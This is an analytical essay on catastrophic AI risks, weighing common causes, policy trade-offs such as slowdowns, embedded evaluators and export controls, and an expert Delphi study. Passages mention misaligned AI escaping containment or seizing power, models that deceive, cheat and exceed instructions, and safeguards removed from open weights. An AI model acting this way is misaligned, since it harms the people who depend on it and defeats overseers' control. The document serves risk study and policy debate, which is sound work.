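Their remedy also depends on politics. They want an international ban, and suggest that nobody be allowed to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. Governments would have to enforce this against companies and states with strong reasons to cheat. So even on their account, competition and institutions help determine whether anyone builds the system.

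Lawfare's review of the book says it leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Wars and cyberattacks could come before then. Some dangers would also remain after alignment was solved. *Alignment is not all you need* points out that the first developer of an obedient AI could use it to dominate everyone else, and that people might lose their economic power even if the developer chose not to. The objection is therefore strongest for loss of control and much weaker for the other four risks.

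### Is corporate power the root?

In *Artificial Power*, a report from the AI Now Institute in New York, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power" in the hands of the big technology companies. They don't say outright that this power causes the other four risks, but much of their account suggests it. They write that companies rush insecure products to market and redesign work in ways that devalue human skill, while the industry's supporters invoke an arms race with China to win government help and avoid scrutiny. Brennan and colleagues even call AGI a "mythology" that makes the companies' plans seem inevitable.

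The institute takes a similar view of AI systems that misbehave. In WIRED's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, separates real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction. Her colleague Boyan Milanov holds AI companies responsible for not following standard cybersecurity practice when their agents go rogue. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes AI as a project whose funders and developers rely on networks of power and wealth and try to preserve them.

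Some of the evidence in *Artificial Power* is already out of date. In 2025 it said that AI had no profitable uses and often failed at basic tasks. Since then, models have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. But Brennan and colleagues say their case doesn't depend on whether AI works well. An effective system can strengthen its owner even more than a faulty one.

A better reply is that rivalry can be dangerous even without powerful companies. The Soviet Union had no large private technology companies, yet it raced the United States to build nuclear weapons. Small employers may also cut jobs because their competitors do. If a government split each AI company into ten, the new companies would each have less power, but they might rush even more.

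It is also unclear whether concentrated power or technical progress came first. Brennan and colleagues write that technology giants moved quickly to secure their advantages around 2012, when it became apparent that more data and computing power could greatly improve existing methods. On this account, a technical discovery helped to concentrate power. The companies then steered research towards methods that few others could afford. Power and technical progress have reinforced each other, so treating power as the only root cause leaves out the role of technical progress.

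### Different routes to disaster

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that an AI disaster could begin with misalignment, misuse, a badly run organisation or competition, and that these routes may have different causes and call for different safeguards. A misaligned system might act strategically and escape weak containment. A terrorist could do great harm with a system that works exactly as its developer intended. Checking customers' identities could stop the terrorist but would do nothing about the misaligned system. A badly run organisation might release a dangerous model because nobody was clearly responsible for stopping the release. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that these routes interact, but they don't think this justifies a single equation for all of them.

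Yet risks that arise in different ways can still share a cause. Smoking causes lung cancer by damaging DNA, and heart disease largely by damaging blood vessels. The two diseases need different treatments, but giving up smoking lowers the risk of both. People who have never smoked can also get either disease, so doctors need to know how much of each risk smoking accounts for.

The same is true of AI. Suppose that ending intense competition would remove 60% of the risk of losing control but only 10% of the risk from terrorists. Competition would be a common cause of both, but someone mainly worried about terrorism should focus on other causes. This is consistent with Sienicki and Sienicki's objection, because risks that need not share causes may still do so. But their objection does rule out assuming that a shared cause is equally important to all five risks.

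### Causes that explain too much

Competition and weak institutions can also explain overfishing, doping in cycling and reckless bank lending before 2008, so a sceptic might reasonably ask what we learn about AI from such general causes. The AI Now Institute itself notes that the AI industry's behaviour isn't unique, and that critics have found similar incentives throughout shareholder capitalism.

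Vague explanations also lead to vague policies. Stix and Maas warn in *Bridging the Gap* (2021) that people may agree that developers should build AI responsibly without agreeing on anything developers must do. They contrast this with a certification scheme that specifies safety tests.

Fisheries show how a broad cause, such as competition, can become useful when it is explained in detail. A crew that leaves a fish in the sea may lose it to another boat, so every crew has a reason to catch too much. Some governments responded by guaranteeing each boat or company a share of the total catch. In 2008, Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham published a study of more than 11,000 fisheries over about half a century. They found that by 2003, fisheries with such shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the others. Blaming "competition" alone wouldn't have led anyone to this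 policy, because designing it required knowing what the crews were competing for and what each lost by waiting.

Formal models of AI races do something similar when they relate a team's precautions to its lead over a rival, so the objection applies more to slogans about a "race" than to these models. But fisheries researchers could draw on thousands of cases, and no comparable set of cases exists yet for the AI models.

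### A rival list of root causes

Some writers on AI safety trace all catastrophic AI risks to a different set of conditions. Their list begins with deep learning, the method behind today's leading models. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a network performs well. Developers can measure that performance, but they can't reliably tell from the numbers how the network will behave in an unfamiliar situation.

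| Condition on the safety list | Closest of the usual common causes | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Developers rely on deep learning without knowing how to do it safely | None | A technical fault that could exist without any rivals |
| Pressure to improve the most powerful capabilities | Competition | Includes ambition and curiosity as well |
| Exploring new designs with no clear stopping point | Weak institutions | The danger lies in the search itself, whoever regulates it |

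Poor understanding of deep learning explains some kinds of loss of control well. A missile-warning system trained on too few examples might report an attack that wasn't happening, and a president might retaliate. Poor understanding also helps explain why competition is a particular problem in AI. Bridge builders compete too, but they can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear, while a company that rushes a deep-learning system has no equally reliable calculation to check it with.

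Poor understanding of deep learning explains misuse less well. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had changed a drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The model did what they asked, so a better understanding of deep learning wouldn't have removed the danger. Better understanding wouldn't save a clerk's job either, since an employer might replace more staff if it could trust the software more.

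The safety list is therefore a good guide to some catastrophes, but it wasn't meant to explain unemployment and can't replace the broader list for all five risks. Both lists could be partly right, in which case the gap between capability and control would come partly from developers' limited understanding of their own systems.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Explaining ordinary and extreme risks together also raises a political worry. According to *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors urged people in 2023 to stop talking about tomorrow's "AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Several writers revived this complaint after the warnings of September 2026. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that AI is already wreaking havoc, so nobody needs to wait for a future catastrophe. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all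 going to die, but not from AI*, calls AI doom a story imposed by the industry. Ahmadzai (2026), in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, accuses companies of orchestrating a panic to invite regulations that protect existing power. But Futrelle (2026), writing in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, concludes from recent reports about AI in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that people should be afraid and governments should regulate aggressively.

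Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this worry. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

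Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

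These are good experiments on how people react to a few headlines. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, or whether a minister who spends a week on superintelligence has less time for benefit systems that wrongly refuse people money. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

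For policy, there is some evidence on each side. The AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* criticises the formal commitments from international AI summits for focusing on a narrow set of future risks and paying less attention to labour, competition and children's safety. But it also reports that Britain's 2023 summit, which put existential risks first, provoked a heated debate about the need to attend to existing harms.

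People who want action on extreme risks might weaken their case by leaving out job loss. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. The paper, which tested messages on 1,063 people, finds that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

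### Working together without agreeing on causes

Several scholars have tried to bring the two camps together. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh call the divide a mistake. They advise people who worry about superintelligence to take an interest in present problems, because today's policies and partnerships could affect what happens later. People who work on present harms could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans.

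Stix and Maas suggest borrowing an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, for instance, had very different ideas about where rights come from. Similarly, someone who fears propaganda at the next election and someone who fears a permanent dictatorship could support the same limits on AI that manipulates voters.

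Stix and Maas also draw on the history of other technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, natural and social scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and missed a chance to influence policy together. Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement without a shared theory may break down when circumstances change. Such an agreement may also end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy.

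Some AI ethicists would rather borrow from corporate risk management. A chemical company has to prepare for a spill next month and for a law, perhaps years away, that might end its main business. It can accept a risk, reduce it, pass it to an insurer or stop the activity that causes it. It should put more effort into larger risks. This approach lets people disagree about probabilities while using the same vocabulary, but it won't satisfy critics who think that deciding which risks to assess is already a political choice.

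Many of the same policies may address both present and future harms from AI. An essay in Lawfare argues that both call for oversight from design and training through to changes after release. People could support such oversight without believing that the harms share a cause, so a successful coalition for it would be poor evidence that they do.

### What would a testable claim say?

80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares called "Unfalsifiable stories of doom". Common-cause claims can have the same fault. One can attribute OpenAI's quick model releases to competition, and when it shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, one can say that the danger had become too obvious to ignore. A theory that fits both decisions equally well would not have predicted either of them.

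A testable claim has to replace "competition" with something measurable, such as the leading company's margin over its nearest rival on a capability index. It also has to name the risks that should change, by how much and how soon, and at least one that should not. For example:

*When the leader's margin halves, the leader spends at least 20% fewer days testing its next model. In the following year, its models help more attackers and its agents exceed their instructions more often, compared with equally capable models that had longer tests. Accidents with its older models don't increase.*

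The numbers are invented, but the claim can be tested. If testing didn't get shorter, competition wouldn't be having the proposed effect. If testing got shorter but the models behaved no worse, the lost testing days wouldn't have mattered much. And if accidents with the older models rose too, something other than hasty testing would probably be responsible.

A good test should also separate the common-cause account from its rivals. Suppose the leading developers all kept to a lower speed limit for two years. The explanations would lead us to expect different things:

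| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Competition is a common cause | Fewer attacks and fewer disobedient agents, even among equally capable models |
| Alignment comes first | The most capable models remain as hard to align, unless research catches up |
| Corporate power is the root | Little improvement while the same companies stay in charge |
| The routes are largely separate | Some risks fall, while others hardly change |

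More than one of these could be right. A test of them also couldn't include extinction as an outcome, since nobody would be left to record it. Sienicki and Sienicki propose studying intermediate quantities instead. The number of days a company spends testing a model would be a good one to start with, but outsiders could study it only if companies published it consistently.

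## Which measures lower several risks at once, and which trade one risk for another?

If rapid progress or competition contributes to several of the five risks, a measure that reduces it should lower those risks together. But the same measure may raise another risk. For example, limiting how fast American companies can develop AI would give safety researchers more time, but it might let a foreign rival catch up.

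In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener studied this problem in medicine and environmental policy. They call the danger a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger the policy adds the "countervailing risk." For example, after the United States banned most uses of DDT in 1972, some farmers switched to pesticides that break down faster in the environment but are much more poisonous to the workers who spray them.

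Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by the kind of harm and by who suffers it. The table gives an AI example of each category.

| | The same people suffer it | Other people suffer it |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: a state slows its military AI to avoid war, and a rival overtakes it and attacks | Risk transfer: banks improve their defences, and hackers turn to hospitals |
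| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: a country licenses only three AI companies to stop terrorists, and the three gain power over its citizens | Risk transformation: a country keeps chips from a rival's army, and poorer countries can't buy the chips they need |

Graham and Wiener also look for "risk-superior" moves, which lower the total risk instead of exchanging one danger for another. An example would be a pesticide that harmed neither wildlife nor farm workers.

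### Six measures and five risks

The next table gives the likely effects of six measures, assuming each works as its supporters intend. "Unclear" means that an effect could go either way or is too small to judge. Many entries are matters of judgement.

| Measure | Job loss | Power concentration | Security threats | Arms races | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing capability growth | Lower | Unclear | Lower | Unclear | Lower |
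| Independent evaluators inside companies | Unclear | Lower | Lower | Unclear | Lower |
| Tighter security for model weights | Unclear | Unclear | Lower | Unclear | Lower |
| Export controls on chips | Unclear | Higher | Lower | Unclear | Unclear |
| Open release of weights | Higher | Lower | Higher | Unclear | Unclear |
| One merged frontier project | Lower | Higher | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

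None of the six measures clearly lowers all five risks. Each measure's effect on arms races is unclear because it depends on how another government responds.

Tighter security makes it harder to steal a model, and harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers. But if it keeps out foreign spies and still lets a chief executive secretly retrain the model, it gives the chief executive more power. Requiring two people to approve every change would restrain insiders too. Security that protects a country's lead may also reduce its need to race, but a rival that can't steal the model has more reason to sabotage it.

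Export controls stop companies from selling advanced chips to certain countries. Speaking for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The table marks security threats as lower because a hostile government with fewer chips could run fewer AI agents. Anthropic also argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its lead in computing power. That is possible, but a state that has fallen behind may instead gamble on systems it doesn't understand.

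Export controls don't rule out all cooperation with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants to maintain export controls but also, in a footnote, applauds the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Export controls concentrate power by keeping scarce computing capacity in fewer countries and by giving officials power over companies at home. When the Commerce Department used them against Anthropic in June, it cited national security concerns but did not define them, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank.

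### Slowing down

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 for "pacing the frontier" doesn't mean stopping. Companies would continue to train models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Amodei sets out three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
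3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second needs government support, partly because some agreements between rival companies would be legally difficult. Fortune reported that the employees who wrote to the US government in July had asked for ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

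In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Studying the alignment of the models available then would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can now study what goes wrong. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

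Extra time would help with other risks, because workers could retrain and software maintainers could repair more flaws. But defenders might lose some of their advantage if the leading companies slowed down while developers of open models did not.

Slowing AI development could either reduce or increase power concentration. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an intelligence explosion in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next in the world, and argues that how likely this is depends partly on how fast AI progresses. A slower pace would give rivals and courts more time to respond. However, if today's leading companies set the limit on speed, they might design it to keep newcomers out.

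In November, Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

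The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of its new model will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. If the new model would make research 6% faster, getting it six weeks late loses 6% of 42 days' research, or about two and a half days.

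A waiting period may do more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept doing this throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement.

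The estimates measure only time. If Anthropic used its six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, the delay was worth more than the few days it gained. It is still an inefficient way to gain time, because Anthropic gives up six weeks of a small lead to gain the world less than a week.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland expects alignment to need many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore wants a pause now and an international deal. The United States might fit a slowdown of a year or two within its lead, but would need China's agreement for one lasting ten years. The Center for American Progress, an American think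 tank, has also urged the two governments to discuss moderating the speed of AI development.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf objects to letting the heads of AI companies decide, and thinks Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic, which could revise them if they ever got in its way. Karpf would rather have regulators enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

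Other executives also have commercial interests in the pace of AI development. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the head of Google DeepMind joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei's call, but Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different objection. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that rivals will copy its safety practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and rivals may copy the speed as well as the practices. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade unless the practices are good enough, and he doubts that Anthropic's are.

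Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can fine the bank. He thinks Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, is a closer parallel. Andersen approved accounts that hid the energy company's huge debts, and in 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for audits and $27 million for other work. An evaluator who sits beside much better-paid Anthropic staff may also hope to join them.

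SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

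Anthropic accepts part of this criticism in principle. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators now have access comparable to an employee's and that Anthropic can't veto their findings.

The evaluators' finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed was unflattering, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) drew attention to the contrast with the calls for a slowdown. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted much of the evidence to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a trade-off, since publishing the evidence would make the evaluators' work easier to check but might intensify the race. One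 remedy would be to show the redacted material to a government inspector with no ties to either organisation.

In his November essay, Amodei moved closer to Karpf's position. He asked for laws to require evaluators at every frontier company and let the government block dangerous models, even ones used only inside a company. Such laws would give evaluators the backing Karpf says they need, but would also increase the government's power, so Amodei wants a clear procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

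### Spread AI or restrict it?

Restricting access to AI makes attacks less likely but concentrates power. Suppose a model can help people make a pandemic virus, one user in a million tries, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If 100 million people can use the model, about 100 will try, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If only 10,000 people can use it, the chance falls to about 0.01%. But those 10,000 people, or whoever chooses them, then have an ability that nobody else has.

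The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores the case for restriction in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (useful) or grey (both useful and harmful), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. No government could have kept glass, metal and electricity from everyone who wanted to destroy a city.

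Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes and solving global problems together. He doesn't claim that this is true. One remedy he considers is to have everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones that AI would monitor. He acknowledges that such surveillance could help a despot. A government might need measures this extreme to stop every attacker, and they would give it a great deal of power.

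In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through society, argue against relying on nonproliferation, their term for limiting who can obtain powerful AI. They think such limits will be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build models is widespread and the cost of matching any given ability keeps falling. And if everyone depends on a few approved models, a single flaw can affect everyone. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks, whatever model the attacker uses. For example, a model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive email meant for advertising from one meant for fraud, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

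Resilience would help against the virus too. If companies that make DNA to order screened their customers so well that each attempt had only a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 9.5% chance of causing a pandemic instead of 63%. This would greatly reduce the risk without restricting AI, but a 9.5% chance of a pandemic would still be unacceptable. Resilience works best against harms that society can survive and learn from, such as most cyberattacks. The case for also restricting access is stronger when a single success would be catastrophic.

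Releasing a model's weights openly is the most extreme way to spread AI. Critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating dangers to win rules that mainly disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, a charge Amodei rejects. Open models limit the power of the leading companies and let independent researchers study safety without asking permission. They also make AI cheaper for employers, which is why the table lists job loss as higher. But anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards with a little more training, and the developer can't recall the copies if someone finds a new danger.

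A government could combine the two approaches by restricting a dangerous ability for a few months while defenders prepare. Software maintainers could fix the flaws that a new model finds before attackers have an equally good model. This would work better for protecting software, which maintainers can patch in weeks, than for protecting people from disease, which may require a new vaccine.

### One Western project

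Some people want to merge all Western work on AGI into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that this would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain that is.

A single project would end the race between Western companies. Forethought doubts the gain would be large, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Rival companies also examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

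The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips might lengthen the American lead and leave time for a pause. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to pause when pausing mattered most.

It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. If spies have an independent 10% chance of stealing from each of three projects, the chance that they succeed at least once is 27%. A single project with the same 10% risk would be safer, and it would probably have more money and government help to protect itself. But it would also be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the three combined.

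The strongest argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. Fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty in the project's models, which would make a coup easier. The project would also be closer to the government and have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. With less access, employers might automate more slowly, which is the only reason the table marks job loss as lower.

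Forethought thinks that how well a single project or several projects are designed matters much more than how many there are. For example, a single project might only train and test models, and let many private companies adapt and sell them. Several projects might need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought admits that its conclusion depends on how it weighs the risks. It puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%, and someone who put it much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce that risk.

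### The alignment trade-off

An AI agent that follows instructions more reliably is more useful to criminals as well as to honest customers. Suppose a cyberattack takes ten steps, and an agent does what its user wants at each step 70% of the time. It will complete the attack about 3% of the time. If better alignment raises the success rate at each step to 97%, it will complete the attack about 74% of the time.

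*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this problem for AGI. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An AGI that reliably obeys a few people might let them do the same.

They don't think the dilemma is unavoidable in principle. If an AGI served everyone's interests, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. An AGI might be aligned just well enough not to seize power, but not well enough to carry out a dictator's long-term plan. The risks also depend on whether an AGI's goals change with its owner's. An AGI that keeps its original goals is harder to misuse, but those goals may stop matching what people want. If it always adopts its owner's latest goals, it will help an owner who becomes a tyrant.

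In practice, the trade-off looks harder to avoid. Developers commonly align today's models by asking people to rate answers, then training the model to give answers like those the raters prefer. The aim is a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make dangerous advice more useful. Training for harmlessness counters this, but users often find ways around it, and a developer can cheaply train it away.

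With another method, researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty, and can then strengthen or weaken them. Researchers at Anthropic acknowledged in 2022 that their technique, in which AI supplies much of the feedback, could make it easier to train "pernicious systems".

An AGI could also refuse to take part in harmful plans. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a very capable agent with a firm goal of resisting misuse to mostly succeed. But safety researchers also want people to be able to correct an AI whose goals are wrong, and anyone who can correct it may also be able to redirect it towards harmful ends. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see more promise in robustness, which keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it. This could also backfire if developers made the wrong behaviour robust.

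They examine only a few techniques, and nobody has yet built the AGI they describe. The trade-off is a poor reason to give up on alignment, since a powerful system that nobody controls would be dangerous even if no criminal could use it. But the trade-off does make it important to ask whom a system obeys and what it refuses to do for them.

### Built in, or a matter of design?

Some measures have a built-in trade-off because the same feature lowers one risk and raises another. Open release lets anyone have the model, which limits the power of the leading companies but also helps attackers. Delaying the release gives defenders time to prepare, but attackers still get the model eventually. Merging projects ends the competition between them but also removes rivals that could check one another. A law could create new checks on the merged project, but a government could later repeal it, whereas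 rivals watch each other to survive. Export controls are meant to keep another state behind, so they will probably cause resentment however carefully officials write them. Officials can still exempt universities and hospitals in poorer countries.

The trade-offs in slowing AI development depend much more on design. A slowdown may protect the leading companies, depending on who writes the rules, and it may help a foreign rival, depending largely on whether the rival slows down too. Evaluators can report privately to a regulator when publishing their findings would help competitors. Alignment is a mixed case because developers can choose which instructions a model refuses, but any method that gives them precise control over the model will also work for someone who takes their place.

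Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for "uniform improvements", which lower the risk of either an AI takeover or catastrophic misuse without raising the other. They suggest reducing races, requiring outside risk assessments, making companies liable for harm and having them check their customers' identities. These suggestions are promising, but a measure that raises neither of these risks may still raise a third. For example, checking every customer's identity would make it harder for criminals to use AI companies' models, but it would also let the companies, and any government that could demand their records, know who was using powerful AI and for what.

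## How do experts rate the five risks against each other?

A government that accepts more of one risk to reduce another needs to know roughly how large each one is. Researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes, so they have to rely on expert estimates.

The most direct comparison comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. This one ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk.

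### The ratings

The study covers 24 risks from a repository at MIT. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

Experts rated the risks under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table gives the average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 for the entries closest to the five risks.

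| Risk | Closest entry in the study | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |
| Power concentration | Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
| Security threats | Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Arms races | Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |

The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and at 5% or more for all 24 even with mitigations. Saeri and colleagues point out that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks.

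Some of the entries match the five risks only loosely. "Competitive dynamics" covers rivalry between companies as well as states, and the harm it describes is the release of unsafe AI, not war. "Inequality and unemployment" includes people who keep their jobs but on worse terms. Gradual loss of control belongs partly under a different entry about people delegating key decisions to AI.

The order of the entries is also uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 12% to 25% for power centralization. Average severity, on a scale of 1 to 5, is 3.49 for both weapons and competition and 3.47 for power centralization.

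Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the rows of the table come from different groups of people. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks and 66 in inequality and unemployment. If people tend to work on the risks that worry them most, each group may have overrated its own.

On one question, all the experts chose up to three of the 24 risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralization with 24%. Both shares are about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. Still, nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose weapons and cyberattacks.

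### Why does competition look easier to reduce?

Mitigations cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition by about 10 percentage points, or more than half, but cut the chance from power centralization by only 7 points. Power centralization started higher, so this difference can't come from the effect Saeri and colleagues warn about, that a risk with a high starting figure has more room to fall.

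The experts' comments suggest some reasons. One thought developers could do "very easy things" to cool the race, such as setting up a jointly owned insurance company that would police its members and set minimum standards. The same expert was less confident about rivalry between states. On power centralization, another objected that pragmatic measures would target safety and not the market, where competition law works slowly. A third argued that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes their power hard to reverse by technical means.

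Job loss also looks hard to reduce, since the estimated chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment is still 11% with mitigations. More careful testing may keep a model from helping a terrorist, but an employer could still use the model to replace staff. Saeri and colleagues think such problems call for competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on models.

The low figure for competition, 7%, is an estimate of the danger if companies and governments make an effort. It does not measure how likely they are to do so, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not.

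### Who is in danger, and who should act?

Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are to each risk, and how responsible each is for dealing with it. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI users and other people affected by AI typically scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but no more than 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 3 or 4 for vulnerability and 4 or 5 for responsibility. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility.

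The same mismatch exists in aviation, where passengers are in danger if manufacturers and regulators do their jobs badly. But aircraft manufacturers have to meet binding standards and can expect lawsuits after a crash, while comparable pressures on AI developers are new or missing. The study team's page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore concludes that voluntary action isn't enough to overcome the collective-action problem between developers. Saeri and colleagues also worry that developers and governments could fail together, since competition gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

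The two groups partly overlap. One participant pointed out that each AI company's employees are in danger from the recklessness of all the other companies.

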